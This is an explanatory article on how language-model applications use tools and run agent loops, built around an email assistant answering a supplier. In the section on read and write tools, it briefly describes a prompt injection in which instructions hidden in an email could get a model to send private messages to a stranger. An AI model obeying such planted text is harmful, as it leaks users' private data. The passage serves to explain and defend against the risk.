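# Tool use and multi-step action in language-model applications, and why some products leave them out

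## What can a language model do with and without tools?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes text as input and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are ordinary software applications that contain such a model. On its own, the model can write an email but cannot send it. With tool use, also called "function calling", the application offers the model a set of operations, the model writes a request for one of them, and the application carries it out. Most developers would call the system an agent if the model keeps making such requests and chooses each step based on the last result. Some products work this way, while others only produce text.

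### Text in, text out

Developers train a model on a very large body of text before anyone uses it. Each use is then a separate call, in which the application assembles text, sends it to the model and gets text back. All the text the model has to work with in one call is its context, which normally includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. If the application offers tools, the context also includes their descriptions and results. Anthropic, which makes Claude, likens the context to a "working memory", as distinct from the training data.

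A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between calls. When a chatbot appears to remember what the user typed ten minutes ago, the application has sent the whole conversation again with the new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who connect their software to Claude, tells them always to send the full history. It also mentions that the earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude. A developer can write them, and the model continues from them as if they were its own. With a newer option, still in beta, Anthropic's servers rather than the model hold the conversation between requests, and the stored copy expires five minutes after the last request.

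Without tools, a model also cannot look anything up. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, list the consequences: its knowledge stops where its training data stop, it struggles to reach current information, and it cannot reliably operate other systems. They also mention exact computation, which is more dependable when a program does it than when the model writes out the digits. Many everyday tasks require none of these abilities. For example, a model needs only the context to summarise or translate a report that the user has pasted in.

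A language model needs tools for tasks it can't do on its own. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the developer specifies which operations exist and what information each one needs, the model determines when to request one, and software outside the model runs it. That software is usually the developer's own application, but web search and a few other tools run on the model provider's servers. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) notes that the surrounding system also holds the passwords and access rights. When a model "sends an email", for example, a program sends it at the model's request, using the user's credentials.

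Tool use is fairly recent. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview from the French data protection authority, describes the ChatGPT of November 2022 as a language model and nothing else. ChatGPT gained web browsing in March 2023, but a general way to connect to other companies' applications only in June 2025. Hu and colleagues report that researchers first got existing models to request tools by putting instructions and examples in the context. From about 2023 they trained models on examples of tool use, and since 2024 they have increasingly trained them by trial and error, with a reward when the task succeeds.

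### A supplier's email, answered five ways

Suppose that a supplier writes about Thursday's meeting and asks what time would suit. The user wants to send back a reply that proposes a time when they are free. Four tools could help:

- search_mail finds messages that match a query.
- read_mail returns the full text of one message.
- read_calendar returns the appointments for a given day.
- send_mail sends a message to a given address.

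The simplest product uses no tools. The user pastes a supplier's email into a text box, adds a few free times and presses a button. The application sends all this to the model in one call and displays the draft that comes back. The user corrects it and sends it from their own mail program. The user chooses every step and does everything except the drafting. This is a user-initiated single call, meaning that the user, rather than a schedule, an incoming message or the model itself, deliberately starts one request to the model, which returns text to the user without running a tool or taking a further step. Its main weakness is that the model can't check the calendar. If the user forgets to include free times, the model may still propose Thursday at three, because a plausible reply to such an email contains a time and nothing in the context indicates whether that hour is free.

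An application can supply the missing facts without giving the model any tools. When the user presses "draft reply", ordinary code fetches the email thread and Thursday's appointments and adds them to the context before calling the model. The code follows a rule the developer set in advance. For large document collections, the usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation. The application cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the application converts it the same way and adds to the context the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Weber points out that the model plays no part in this retrieval and only writes an answer from the material. The model therefore cannot make up for a poor rule. If the supplier mentioned in another thread that mornings are impossible, code that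 fetches only the current thread will miss it, and the model has no way to retrieve it.

A single tool call lets the model choose what the application does. Suppose the user types "When am I free on Thursday?" and the context contains a description of read_calendar. The model returns a request to run read_calendar for Thursday instead of a prose answer, and the application runs it and shows the result to the user. The model has chosen the operation and the date, but it never receives the result, so nothing in the calendar can prompt a further step. This design is simple, but it can still do harm. If the tool is send_mail, one call can send the supplier a message that the model wrote. Many of the assistants that software companies sell as "copilots" work in roughly this way. In Weber's typical case, one model call works out what the user wants, a second operates the matching function of the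 host program, and the user sees the effect and can keep it or ask for a change.

A developer who knows which steps the reply will need can write them beforehand as a workflow. The code fetches the supplier's latest email, has the model extract the date, reads the calendar for that date, has the model write a reply and saves the reply as a draft. The workflow may branch (if Thursday is full, read Friday), and the code can check the output of one step before starting the next. The developer has chosen the order, the application carries it out, and the model only fills in the contents of certain steps. Business software often starts such workflows on a schedule or when some event occurs, and they then run unattended except at any checkpoints the developer has added. In the example, the arrival of the supplier's email would start the workflow while the user was at lunch. How the workflow starts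 is a separate decision from the order of its steps, and the same workflow could instead wait for the user to press a button.

Finally, the developer can let the model choose the order of the steps. Suppose the user writes "sort out Thursday with the supplier", and the model has all four tools. It requests search_mail, which returns two threads. It requests read_mail for both, and the second shows that the supplier can only do afternoons. It requests read_calendar, finds Thursday afternoon full, requests Friday's appointments, and then requests send_mail with a proposal for Friday at two. After each request, the application runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step or stops. An application that works this way is called an agent. Nobody wrote the sequence in advance, and a different mailbox would have led to a different one. The application still carries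 out every action, and it usually limits the number of rounds. The biggest change is in what the user sees. In Weber's comparison, the user of a chatbot checks each answer and the user of a copilot checks each action, while the user of a coding agent (an agent that writes and tests software) sees only the final result, after a number of model calls that nobody fixed in advance.

### What people mean by "agent"

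Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for developers in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The distinction matters because it determines whether to look for the cause of a failure in the developer's code or in a choice the model made while running.

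Some systems are hard to classify as either workflows or agents. In one pattern, a central model decides how to split up a task and hands the parts to other models. Schluntz and Zhang call this a workflow, but Weber reports that some authors class it as autonomous because a model determines the number of calls. Schluntz and Zhang also advise developers to look for the simplest design that works, and say that for many applications a single call with retrieval and a few worked examples is usually enough. That advice is now two years old and models have improved a great deal since, so it is not conclusive evidence of how much an agent would add today.

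Other people use the word "agent" much more loosely. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, concluded that people who build with language models had by then mostly settled on one: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This fits Anthropic's sense well. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and explicitly excludes simple chatbots and single-turn uses of a model. The same guide uses "workflow" for the series of steps that an agent manages, whereas Anthropic uses it for the alternative to an agent. Weber's working definition is the broadest of these and counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, with or without tools,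 so the user who pasted an email into a text box was using one.

Public bodies also define agents in different ways. Darous quotes the British data protection regulator, which describes an agent as software that carries out tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy". This description is broad enough to include systems without a language model. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI" and generally uses the second term for several agents that work together.

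Lassiter and Bent (2026) argue in *Defining AI Agents* that confusion over what counts as an agent makes research results hard to compare, because a system that calls one tool and a system that pursues a goal over many steps can carry the same label. They also cite a study in which users hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they were unsure how far it would go. The label is therefore a poor guide for judging a product. It is more informative to ask who chooses the next step and what that step can access or change.

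### Tools that read and tools that write

Three of the four tools in the example, search_mail, read_mail and read_calendar, are read tools, which fetch information without changing the mailbox or calendar. A write tool, such as send_mail, changes something or sends something out. OpenAI's guide makes a similar distinction between "data" tools and "action" tools, and suggests rating each tool's risk by whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Write tools differ a lot in risk. A tool that saved the reply as a draft would also be a write tool, but the user could delete the draft, whereas nobody can reliably recall a sent email.

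Products build on this distinction between reading and making changes. One permission setting that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT lets it read from a connected application without asking but requires it to ask before changing anything. Some researchers go further and treat making changes as the defining feature of an agent. Darous quotes Inria, the French computer science institute, as saying that agentic AI is characterised by autonomy in action, not just access to information. On that view, an assistant that searched the mailbox in a loop for an hour and then wrote a summary would hardly count as an agent, though it meets Willison's definition.

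A program that connects to someone else's tools needs a way to tell which ones only read data and which can change or destroy it. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive. An application can then skip the confirmation for read-only tools and show a warning for destructive ones. A tool with no label is treated as one that may change or destroy things. The protocol's maintainers (2026) stress that the labels are only hints, since a provider can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

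The risk of a tool for searching email depends on which other tools are available alongside it. With search_mail alone, private messages enter the model's context and the answer appears on the user's screen. If send_mail is also available, the model can send the contents of those messages to a stranger, which might be the aim of someone who hid instructions for the model in an email (a prompt injection). Labeling each tool separately is therefore not enough to estimate what the whole product can do.

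Any of the five designs could help the user answer the supplier. In all of them the model turns a context into text, but they differ in what the surrounding software does with that text and in how much happens before a person looks. To compare them, we need to ask what each step along this range adds to the user's chances of getting the right reply sent, and what it puts at risk.

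## How does a tool call work?

Suppose the user of the email assistant types "When am I free on Thursday?" on Monday 7 December 2026. To answer in a sentence, the application calls the model twice. In the first call, the model requests Thursday's appointments. The application fetches them and includes them in the second call, and the model writes the answer.

### From the definition to the answer

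The developer first has to write a definition of read_calendar. Providers expect definitions in JSON, a plain-text notation that stores data as named fields. In Anthropic's format, this one could look as follows:

```json
{
  "name": "read_calendar",
  "description": "Returns the user's appointments for one day, with start and end times. Use it when the user asks whether or when they are free. It does not cover other people's calendars.",
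  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "date": {
        "type": "string",
        "format": "date",
        "description": "The day to read, as YYYY-MM-DD"
      }
    },
    "required": ["date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The "input_schema" part follows JSON Schema, a standard for describing which fields a piece of JSON may contain and what values they can take. Here it requires a date and allows no other fields. OpenAI's guide to function calling describes nearly the same format but calls this part "parameters". The description is prose for the model to work from, and Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detail in it "by far the most important factor in tool performance". OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. The definition does not include the program that reads the calendar,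 and the model never receives it.

The application sends the definition with the user's question. A language model has no separate input for tools, so the provider's software writes the definition into the context as text. Anthropic's published template first tells the model that it has tools available, then explains how to write a call, lists the definitions and adds the developer's own instructions. OpenAI writes the definitions in a syntax its models encountered in training and inserts them into the system message, the part of the context that holds the developer's instructions.

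The model then produces text, as it always does. When it calls a tool, the text names the tool and gives the arguments, which are the values for the fields in the schema. The provider's software picks the call out of the text and passes it to the application as a separate block:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_07",
  "name": "read_calendar",
  "input": { "date": "2026-12-10" }
}
```

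The reply also includes a stop reason, which indicates that the model is waiting for a tool result. The calendar has not changed yet. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." If the application discarded the block, the request would have no effect.

The application looks up the requested name among the functions it contains and reports an error if there is no match. A carefully written application also checks that the date exists, that this user is allowed to read this calendar and, for riskier tools, that the user has agreed. It then runs ordinary code that queries the calendar. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply any value that the application already has. For instance, the application has a record of who is logged in, so the definition above has no field for whose calendar to read, and the model cannot request a colleague's.

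The application sends the result back under the identifier of the call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_07",
  "content": "09:00-10:30 Budget review; 13:00-17:00 Site visit"
}
```

Because the model keeps nothing between requests, this second request repeats everything from the first and adds the model's tool call and its result. The model can now write that the user is free on Thursday from 10:30 to 13:00 and after 17:00. If the calendar were offline, the application could return an error message instead, and the model would have to respond to that.

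### A valid call can still be wrong

Models generate text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. This procedure does not guarantee valid JSON. If the model leaves out a bracket, or writes "Thursday" where the schema requires a date, the application cannot run the call.

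Constrained decoding prevents such errors. Before picking each token, the software finds which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. Once the model has opened the arguments for read_calendar, the only field it can name is "date". Only a digit can follow the characters "2026-12-".

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes constrained decoding, in which the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for computing which tokens are permitted at any point. At the time of the announcement, this conversion usually delayed the first request with a new schema by less than ten seconds. On OpenAI's test of complicated schemas, a GPT-4 model from June 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A GPT-4o model trained to follow such schemas reached 93%, or 100% with constrained decoding. vLLM, an open-source program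 for running models, also supports constrained decoding.

OpenAI calls the option "strict mode" and recommends always turning it on for tools. Even in strict mode, the model can refuse a request in ordinary words, and a reply that reaches the length limit breaks off in the middle of the JSON. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as saying that failures become "rarer but more catastrophic", since a confused model can get stuck printing technically valid output.

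The larger gap is that a schema governs only the form of a call. Suppose the developer forgot to put today's date in the context. The model then has to guess the year, and most of its training data come from earlier years. It requests the appointments for 2025-12-11, which was also a Thursday. The format is right, the date exists and the user has permission to read the calendar, so every check passes. The application returns an empty list because the user had no appointments that day. The assistant then reports that Thursday is free, when the user actually has a budget review and a site visit.

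The developer could guard against this mistake by supplying the current date, or by having the assistant give the full date in its answer so that the user has a chance to notice the error. A stricter schema would not catch it, because nothing in the schema indicates that the user meant 10 December.

Other mistakes happen when a schema doesn't specify a convention, such as a date format. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a tool for filing support tickets that defines the due date only as text. The schema therefore allows both "Nov 6, 2024" and "2024-11-06", even if the ticket system accepts only one of them. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding a few sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

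### How models learned to request tools

ReAct is the best known of the early methods that relied on instructions in the context. It prompts the model to write a thought and then an action. The application carries out the action and adds the result as an observation, and the model continues from there. Hu and colleagues note that all this text makes each use slow and expensive, and that the method often fails on tasks with many steps.

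In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to use tools without large numbers of human-labelled examples. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and gave it a few sample calls for each of five tools, including a calculator and a calendar that returned today's date. The model then proposed places in ordinary web text where a call might help. The researchers ran all the proposed calls and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict.

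The researchers measured the model's loss on the next few tokens, L = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ), which is low when the model gives a high probability p to the tokens xₜ that follow. The weights wₜ shrink with distance and reach zero after five tokens. L⁺ is the loss when the model has both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses: with no call, and with a call but no result. The researchers kept a call only if L⁻ − L⁺ was at least a threshold τ. For example, a sentence might report that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator result of 0.29 makes "29%" much easier to predict, so a call just before "29%" is likely to be kept.

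They then trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls inserted. When the finished model wrote a call, the software interrupted it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. The researchers allowed only one call per input so that the model could not keep calling tools forever. On three tests of completing factual statements, Toolformer beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points. It also beat the original GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. Toolformer sent 98% of these statements to a question-answering tool, which was a language model trained to answer such questions. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn when to call a tool, but the facts mostly came from the tool.

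Tool use became a standard product feature a few months later. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a request needed a function and to reply with matching JSON. For example, "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" would become a call to a send_email function with a recipient and a body. Developers no longer had to invent a format and hope that the model would follow it. In *OpenAI*, a post about the release, Willison described the feature as "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern".

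Researchers then produced many more examples. Hu and colleagues describe ToolLLM, which trained a model on more than 16,000 real web services, and APIGen, which generated practice calls automatically, ran them, and discarded those that failed. Gorilla trained its model to work from documentation retrieved at the time of use, because services change after training ends. But a model that only imitates good examples gets little practice at recovering from its own errors.

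Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, provides that practice. One system in the survey, ReTool, rewards correct answers and discourages unnecessary calls. Another, Search-R1, rewards only the final answer, and its model learned to reword searches that had found nothing useful. But a reward given only at the end doesn't show which of twenty steps deserved it, and an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. Some researchers therefore score the intermediate steps too.

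This training can make a model work better with the tools it practised on than with similar ones. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for a few common operations, such as editing files and running commands. It reports that Claude uses these more reliably than a developer's own versions because it was trained on thousands of successful runs with them. *Better models worse tools*, a blog post from July 2026, suggests that a newer model may handle an unfamiliar editing tool worse than its predecessor did. If the training software quietly repairs slightly malformed calls, the model is rewarded even when it invents extra fields, so training does little to correct the habit. The post infers this from how the models behave, since outsiders cannot inspect the training.

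### Inside the decision to call a tool

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the point where they choose between a tool call and a plain answer. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that begins every tool call with a special marker, so the first token reveals the choice. They built 500 pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb. The model called its tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in prose when asked to "discuss" the same function.

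A model processes text in a stack of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers copied these numbers from the "write" version of a request into the "discuss" version, one layer at a time. At layer 24, copying the numbers for the last position in the prompt produced a tool call on every request in the test set. They averaged the difference between the two versions' numbers at that layer to get what they call the tool-call vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state made the model call a tool, and subtracting it stopped the call.

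The same vector worked outside programming. After the researchers adjusted its length, it switched calls on and off in all their tests with web search, database queries and email. Its effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where subtracting it stopped 37% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls at 70% of the points where the model would have answered in text. A random vector of the same length changed almost nothing.

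Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to find out what makes models tend to call tools. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 85% for neutrally worded requests and 0.4% for requests with verbs like "discuss". Without the template that shows how to write a call, the probability was almost zero for both kinds of request. With the template alone, it was close to 100% for both. So the template creates a strong tendency to call a tool, and certain verbs suppress it. The researchers found the same pattern in seven models from three families.

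This suggests that describing tools in the prompt also pushes the model towards using them. However, the researchers kept only pairs in which the change of verb flipped the choice, so their results can't be used to estimate how often wording matters in everyday use. They did not test whether the model picked the right tool or the right arguments. The models were also small, with 4 to 24 billion parameters, and in the main experiments the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many current models do before they answer.

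### Settings that limit what the model can request

By default, the model determines whether to call a tool and which one. OpenAI's guide describes settings that let a developer override this for each request:

| Setting | What the model can do | With the four email tools |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Answer in text or call any of the tools | It might read the calendar, send a message or just reply |
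| Required | Call at least one tool of its choice | It cannot reply in text alone |
| Named tool | Call the tool that the developer names | It must call read_calendar |
| Allowed subset | Call only the tools on a shorter list | It can search and read but not send |
| None | Answer in text only | It can write a draft but request nothing |

Anthropic implements the "required" and "named tool" settings by starting the model's reply with a tool call. The model then cannot explain itself first, and it skips any reasoning it would normally do before answering. Some recent models no longer accept these settings. Anthropic's *定義工具*, a newer edition of *Define tools* in Chinese, lists Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as rejecting requests that force a call. They still accept "automatic" and "none", so developers can still forbid tool calls.

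The last two rows of the table matter most for limiting a product. With an allowed subset, the application can block send_mail in requests that should only read, while still sending the same full list of definitions every time. Sending the same list is cheaper because the provider can reuse text it has already processed. "None" blocks every call. To test Toolformer without tools in 2023, Schick and colleagues similarly set the probability of the marker that opens a call to zero.

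These settings affect what the model can request, but the application's code determines what happens. If the application has no code for sending mail, the model cannot send any. A developer who wants no tool use can leave out the tool definitions and the code that runs the tools.

A separate setting controls whether the model can make parallel calls, meaning several calls in one reply. For example, it can request Thursday's and Friday's appointments together. Each call gets its own identifier so that the application can match the results. OpenAI advises developers to write code that expects several calls, but developers can also limit the model to one, as the sample code in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* does. The limit applies to each reply separately, so the model can still request another tool once it has a result. An application that repeats this cycle is running an agent.

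### Tools that the provider runs

The developer's application runs most tools, including read_calendar. It also runs the ready-made tools for editing files and running commands, even though Anthropic wrote their definitions.

A few tools, such as web search, page fetching and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, and the developer only has to switch them on in the request. The model can then search, read the results and search again before the application receives anything. If the model reaches the limit on rounds, the application receives a reply marked as paused, which it can send back for the model to continue.

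A single request with web search switched on may set off several model calls and several searches. The reply usually lists the searches, but only after they have run, so the application can't check each one first. To restrict a product to single model calls, a developer also has to switch off tools like this, even if the application's own code contains no loop.

### The cost of a long list of tools

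An assistant for a whole company might need email, calendars, customer records and a dozen other systems. Developers used to write a separate connection for each one. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets the owner of a system publish a server, a program that lists its tools and carries out calls to them. Any application that supports the protocol can fetch the definitions, put them in the model's context and forward the model's calls to the server. The model still receives definitions and writes requests, as it would without the protocol.

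Developers can easily add far more tools than a task needs. Anthropic calculated that connecting five common services, including GitHub and Slack, adds 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. The application sends these definitions again with every request, and providers charge for them as input, though repeated text usually costs less.

Long tool lists also lead to mistakes. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when two tools have similar names, such as one for notifying a user and one for notifying a channel. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, but calls this a soft suggestion.

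Tool search lets the model find tools as it needs them. The context initially contains a search tool and perhaps a few frequently used tools. To read a calendar, the model searches for "calendar", and the software adds the matching definitions to the context. In Anthropic's internal tests in November 2025, this raised accuracy with large collections of tools from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was much more accurate than Opus 4 when given the full list without tool search, and today's models are probably more accurate still.

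Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) tested a search system from their company, Arcade.dev, in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*. The system's catalogue has about 8,200 tools, whose definitions total 1.76 million tokens, more than any model they tested could hold. For a fair comparison, they used 100 of the tools and gave two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, either the full list of 100 or the search system. Search cut the input by 17% with Codex and 40% with Claude Code, and lowered the combined bill by about 14%. The agents completed nearly the same number of tasks either way (276 against 273 out of 327 with Codex, and 74 against 76 out of 81 with Claude Code). This is good evidence that search saves money on long tool lists, but no evidence that it improves accuracy.

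Search also takes an extra step. On short tasks with 8 to 37 tools, it increased the input by a median of 22%, and Partee and colleagues estimate that a plain list uses less input below about 25 to 28 tools. The email assistant has only four tools, so it would gain nothing from search.

### Structured answers without tools

A schema can also shape an answer when there is no tool to run. Suppose the user presses "draft reply" and the application needs to put the subject, the text and the proposed time into separate boxes. It can send a schema with those three fields, and constrained decoding ensures that the answer contains them. The model calls no tools, and the product still makes only one request to the model, which returns text. OpenAI offers this as an option separate from function calling, and one of its examples extracts tasks, deadlines and the people responsible from meeting notes.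 According to OpenAI, its older JSON mode ensures valid JSON but not any particular fields.

People often confuse structured output with tool use because both rely on the same schemas. For a time, developers used tool definitions to get structured answers, and Willison describes defining a function "that I have no intention of executing" for this purpose. A tool definition in a request therefore doesn't prove that the product acts on anything.

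A model's output can also trigger an action when the request includes no tools. If the application sends the email as soon as the three fields come back, the effect is the same as if the model had called send_mail. Finding out whether a product lets the model act therefore requires looking at the code that receives the model's output.

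## How does repeating tool calls make a model an agent?

To answer "When am I free on Thursday?", the application called the model twice and ran one tool in between. An agent repeats this exchange until the model replies without requesting a tool. The code for this is short:

```
context = instructions + tool definitions + user's request
repeat up to 20 times:
    reply = call_model(context)
    add reply to context
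    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run_tool(call)     (or an error message)
        add result to context
tell the user that the agent reached its limit
```

Anthropic's documentation describes the same agent loop. The model may also answer single calls elsewhere in the product. In the loop, it becomes part of an agent because the application returns each tool result to it and accepts another request.

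### The supplier's email in five rounds

Suppose the user types "Sort out Thursday with the supplier" on Monday 7 December, and the model has all four email tools. The loop might run as follows:

| Round | The model requests | The application returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_mail for "supplier Thursday" | No messages |
| 2 | search_mail for "Thursday meeting" | Two threads with Marta Lind of a packaging company |
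| 3 | read_mail for both threads | Lind asks what time on Thursday would suit, and mentions in the other thread that she can only do afternoons |
| 4 | read_calendar for 10 and 11 December | Thursday: budget review 09:00-10:30, site visit 13:00-17:00. Friday: nothing after 12:00 |
| 5 | send_mail to Lind, proposing Friday at 14:00 | Message sent |

The loop ends on the sixth call to the model, when the output contains no tool call, only the reply "I've suggested Friday at two, because you're on a site visit on Thursday afternoon."

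The first search found nothing because suppliers rarely call themselves suppliers in their own emails. The empty result went into the context like any other, and the model searched again with different words. In a workflow, the developer would have had to foresee the empty result and write a rule for it.

Some steps must happen in a fixed order. For example, the model can't request read_mail until search_mail has returned the message identifiers. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a file by its name, although the tool only accepts a code returned by an earlier "open" call. The agent fails and tries again, and it can make the same mistake in the next task because it has kept nothing from this one. The researchers let a model try out a set of tools once in a sandbox (an isolated environment), recorded the responses, and added short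 excerpts from these records to the context during later tasks. On multi-turn tasks from BFCL, a widely used test of tool calling, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75%.

### What the loop adds, and what the user no longer sees

The loop lets the model choose each step based on the last result, correct some of its errors, and keep working while the user does something else. According to Anthropic's guide to building agents, it is crucial for the agent to get "ground truth" from its environment at each step, for example from tool results.

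The model can only correct an error that leaves some sign in the context. An empty search result is an obvious sign, but if the model checks the calendar for the wrong year, an empty day looks like a free one. In the next step of the loop, the model sends the supplier an invitation for a time when the user is busy. Anthropic's guide warns of such "compounding errors" and recommends extensive testing in a sandbox.

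The loop also removes a check that simpler products have by default. A user who has to copy a draft into an email before sending it will normally read it. The agent loop passes each result to the next step automatically, so the user has no natural point at which to review it. In the example, the user sees nothing between typing the request and learning that the email has been sent. If the model had picked the wrong Thursday meeting in round 2, the user might have first learned of the mistake from a recipient.

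A developer can restore a human check, for instance by having the application pause for the user's approval before it calls send_mail. The user then judges the fifth step without having followed the first four. The proposed email looks reasonable, but the user can't tell whether Friday afternoon is free without opening the calendar.

### From ReAct to reasoning models

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and influential account of this loop. At step t, the agent's context is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), the sequence of observations o and actions a so far, and the model picks its next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). Actions normally come from a set A of operations such as searches. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of everything the model could write in ordinary language. An action from L, called a "thought", has no effect outside the model and returns no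 observation, but it becomes part of the context, so it can influence later actions.

The researchers used Google's PaLM-540B, in most tests without further training. They gave it a few handwritten examples and three operations: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on the page, and finish with an answer. In checking factual claims, ReAct was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.9% for acting without reasoning and 56.3% for reasoning without tools. On questions that required combining facts from several pages, ReAct scored 27.4%, compared with 29.4% for reasoning without tools.

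A review of 200 of the runs on these questions showed why neither method was clearly better. When the model only reasoned, 56% of its failures came from invented facts or reasoning, while none of ReAct's did. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Combining the two methods worked best on both tests.

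ReAct beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success in the household game to worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather than to the written thoughts. In its experiments, small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupted that success. On the two Wikipedia tests, adding thoughts improved results by only about two percentage points. The 2022 results are therefore weak evidence that writing down thoughts improved the actions. The criticism applies less to current agents, which learn to use tools in training and don't depend on a few examples in the prompt.

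Current reasoning models produce their thoughts without a ReAct prompt. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* contrasts two runs in which the user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 and how it compares with the monthly average. In one run, the model reasons once at the start, then calls a calculator, queries a database and answers. In the other, it also reasons after each result, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking. The application has to send the reasoning back unchanged with each tool result, or the model loses it.

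Developers now also train models inside the loop. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from MiniMax, describes models built for work that takes "hundreds of interleaved reasoning and action steps". To create practice tasks, MiniMax collected bug fixes from public software projects and had the model repair each bug as an agent in a sandbox. Tests then checked that the bug was gone and that what had worked before still worked.

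### Programs instead of single requests

A provider's servers can run the loop instead of the application for tools such as web search. A limit in the application's own code, like the 20 rounds above, does not apply to those rounds. If the model requests both a web search and one of the application's tools in the same reply, Anthropic's servers return control to the application before they run the search.

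In another variant, the model writes a program that calls the tools, instead of requesting each call itself. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a version in which Anthropic's servers run the program in a sandbox. When the program calls a tool, it pauses until the developer's application runs the tool and returns the result. Only the program's final output enters the model's context. For example, a program can look up the expenses of 20 employees and return only the names of those who have overspent their budgets. If the model requested each lookup itself, thousands of expense items would enter its context.

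In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), Patel, Sen and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested how well 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic write such programs. Each model did 309 tasks from BFCL twice, once with ordinary tool calls in JSON and once with a Python program. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required call with the right arguments.

Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with programs as with JSON, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points. Yet the average over all 14 was slightly lower with programs (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%). Three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost between 20 and 27 points because they wrote the characters "\n" where the program needed real line breaks, which crashed the programs. Without these three, the average was 82.3% with programs and 78.0% with JSON.

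Programs had a clearer advantage when a task needed many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 reliably requested up to 70 lookups in one reply, but it got only 75% of tasks right at 72 lookups and none at 100. With a program, it handled 100 lookups without error. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 with or without a program.

The results for chains of dependent calls are much less informative. Six models did better with programs, seven did worse, and one did equally well both ways. The test also used dummy tools that only returned their arguments. In one task, the model had to compute the circumference of a circle with one tool and pass the result to another. Its program called the first tool, but calculated the circumference itself and passed that figure to the second. A model can do this with geometry, but it can't work out the contents of a supplier's email without a tool that retrieves them. The study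 therefore shows that recent models can write correct calls as programs, but not that agents complete more real tasks this way.

A program resembles a workflow that the model has just written. Its code is fixed while it runs, so it can handle an empty search result only if the model anticipated one. Programs help little when each step depends on the model's judgement of the last result. In Anthropic's tests on customer-service tasks with one or two calls per turn, using programs left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more. Programs also allow more actions to happen before the model receives any result. A faulty one could send fifty emails in that time, unless the application, which still handles each call, refused some of them.

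### Handing work to other agents

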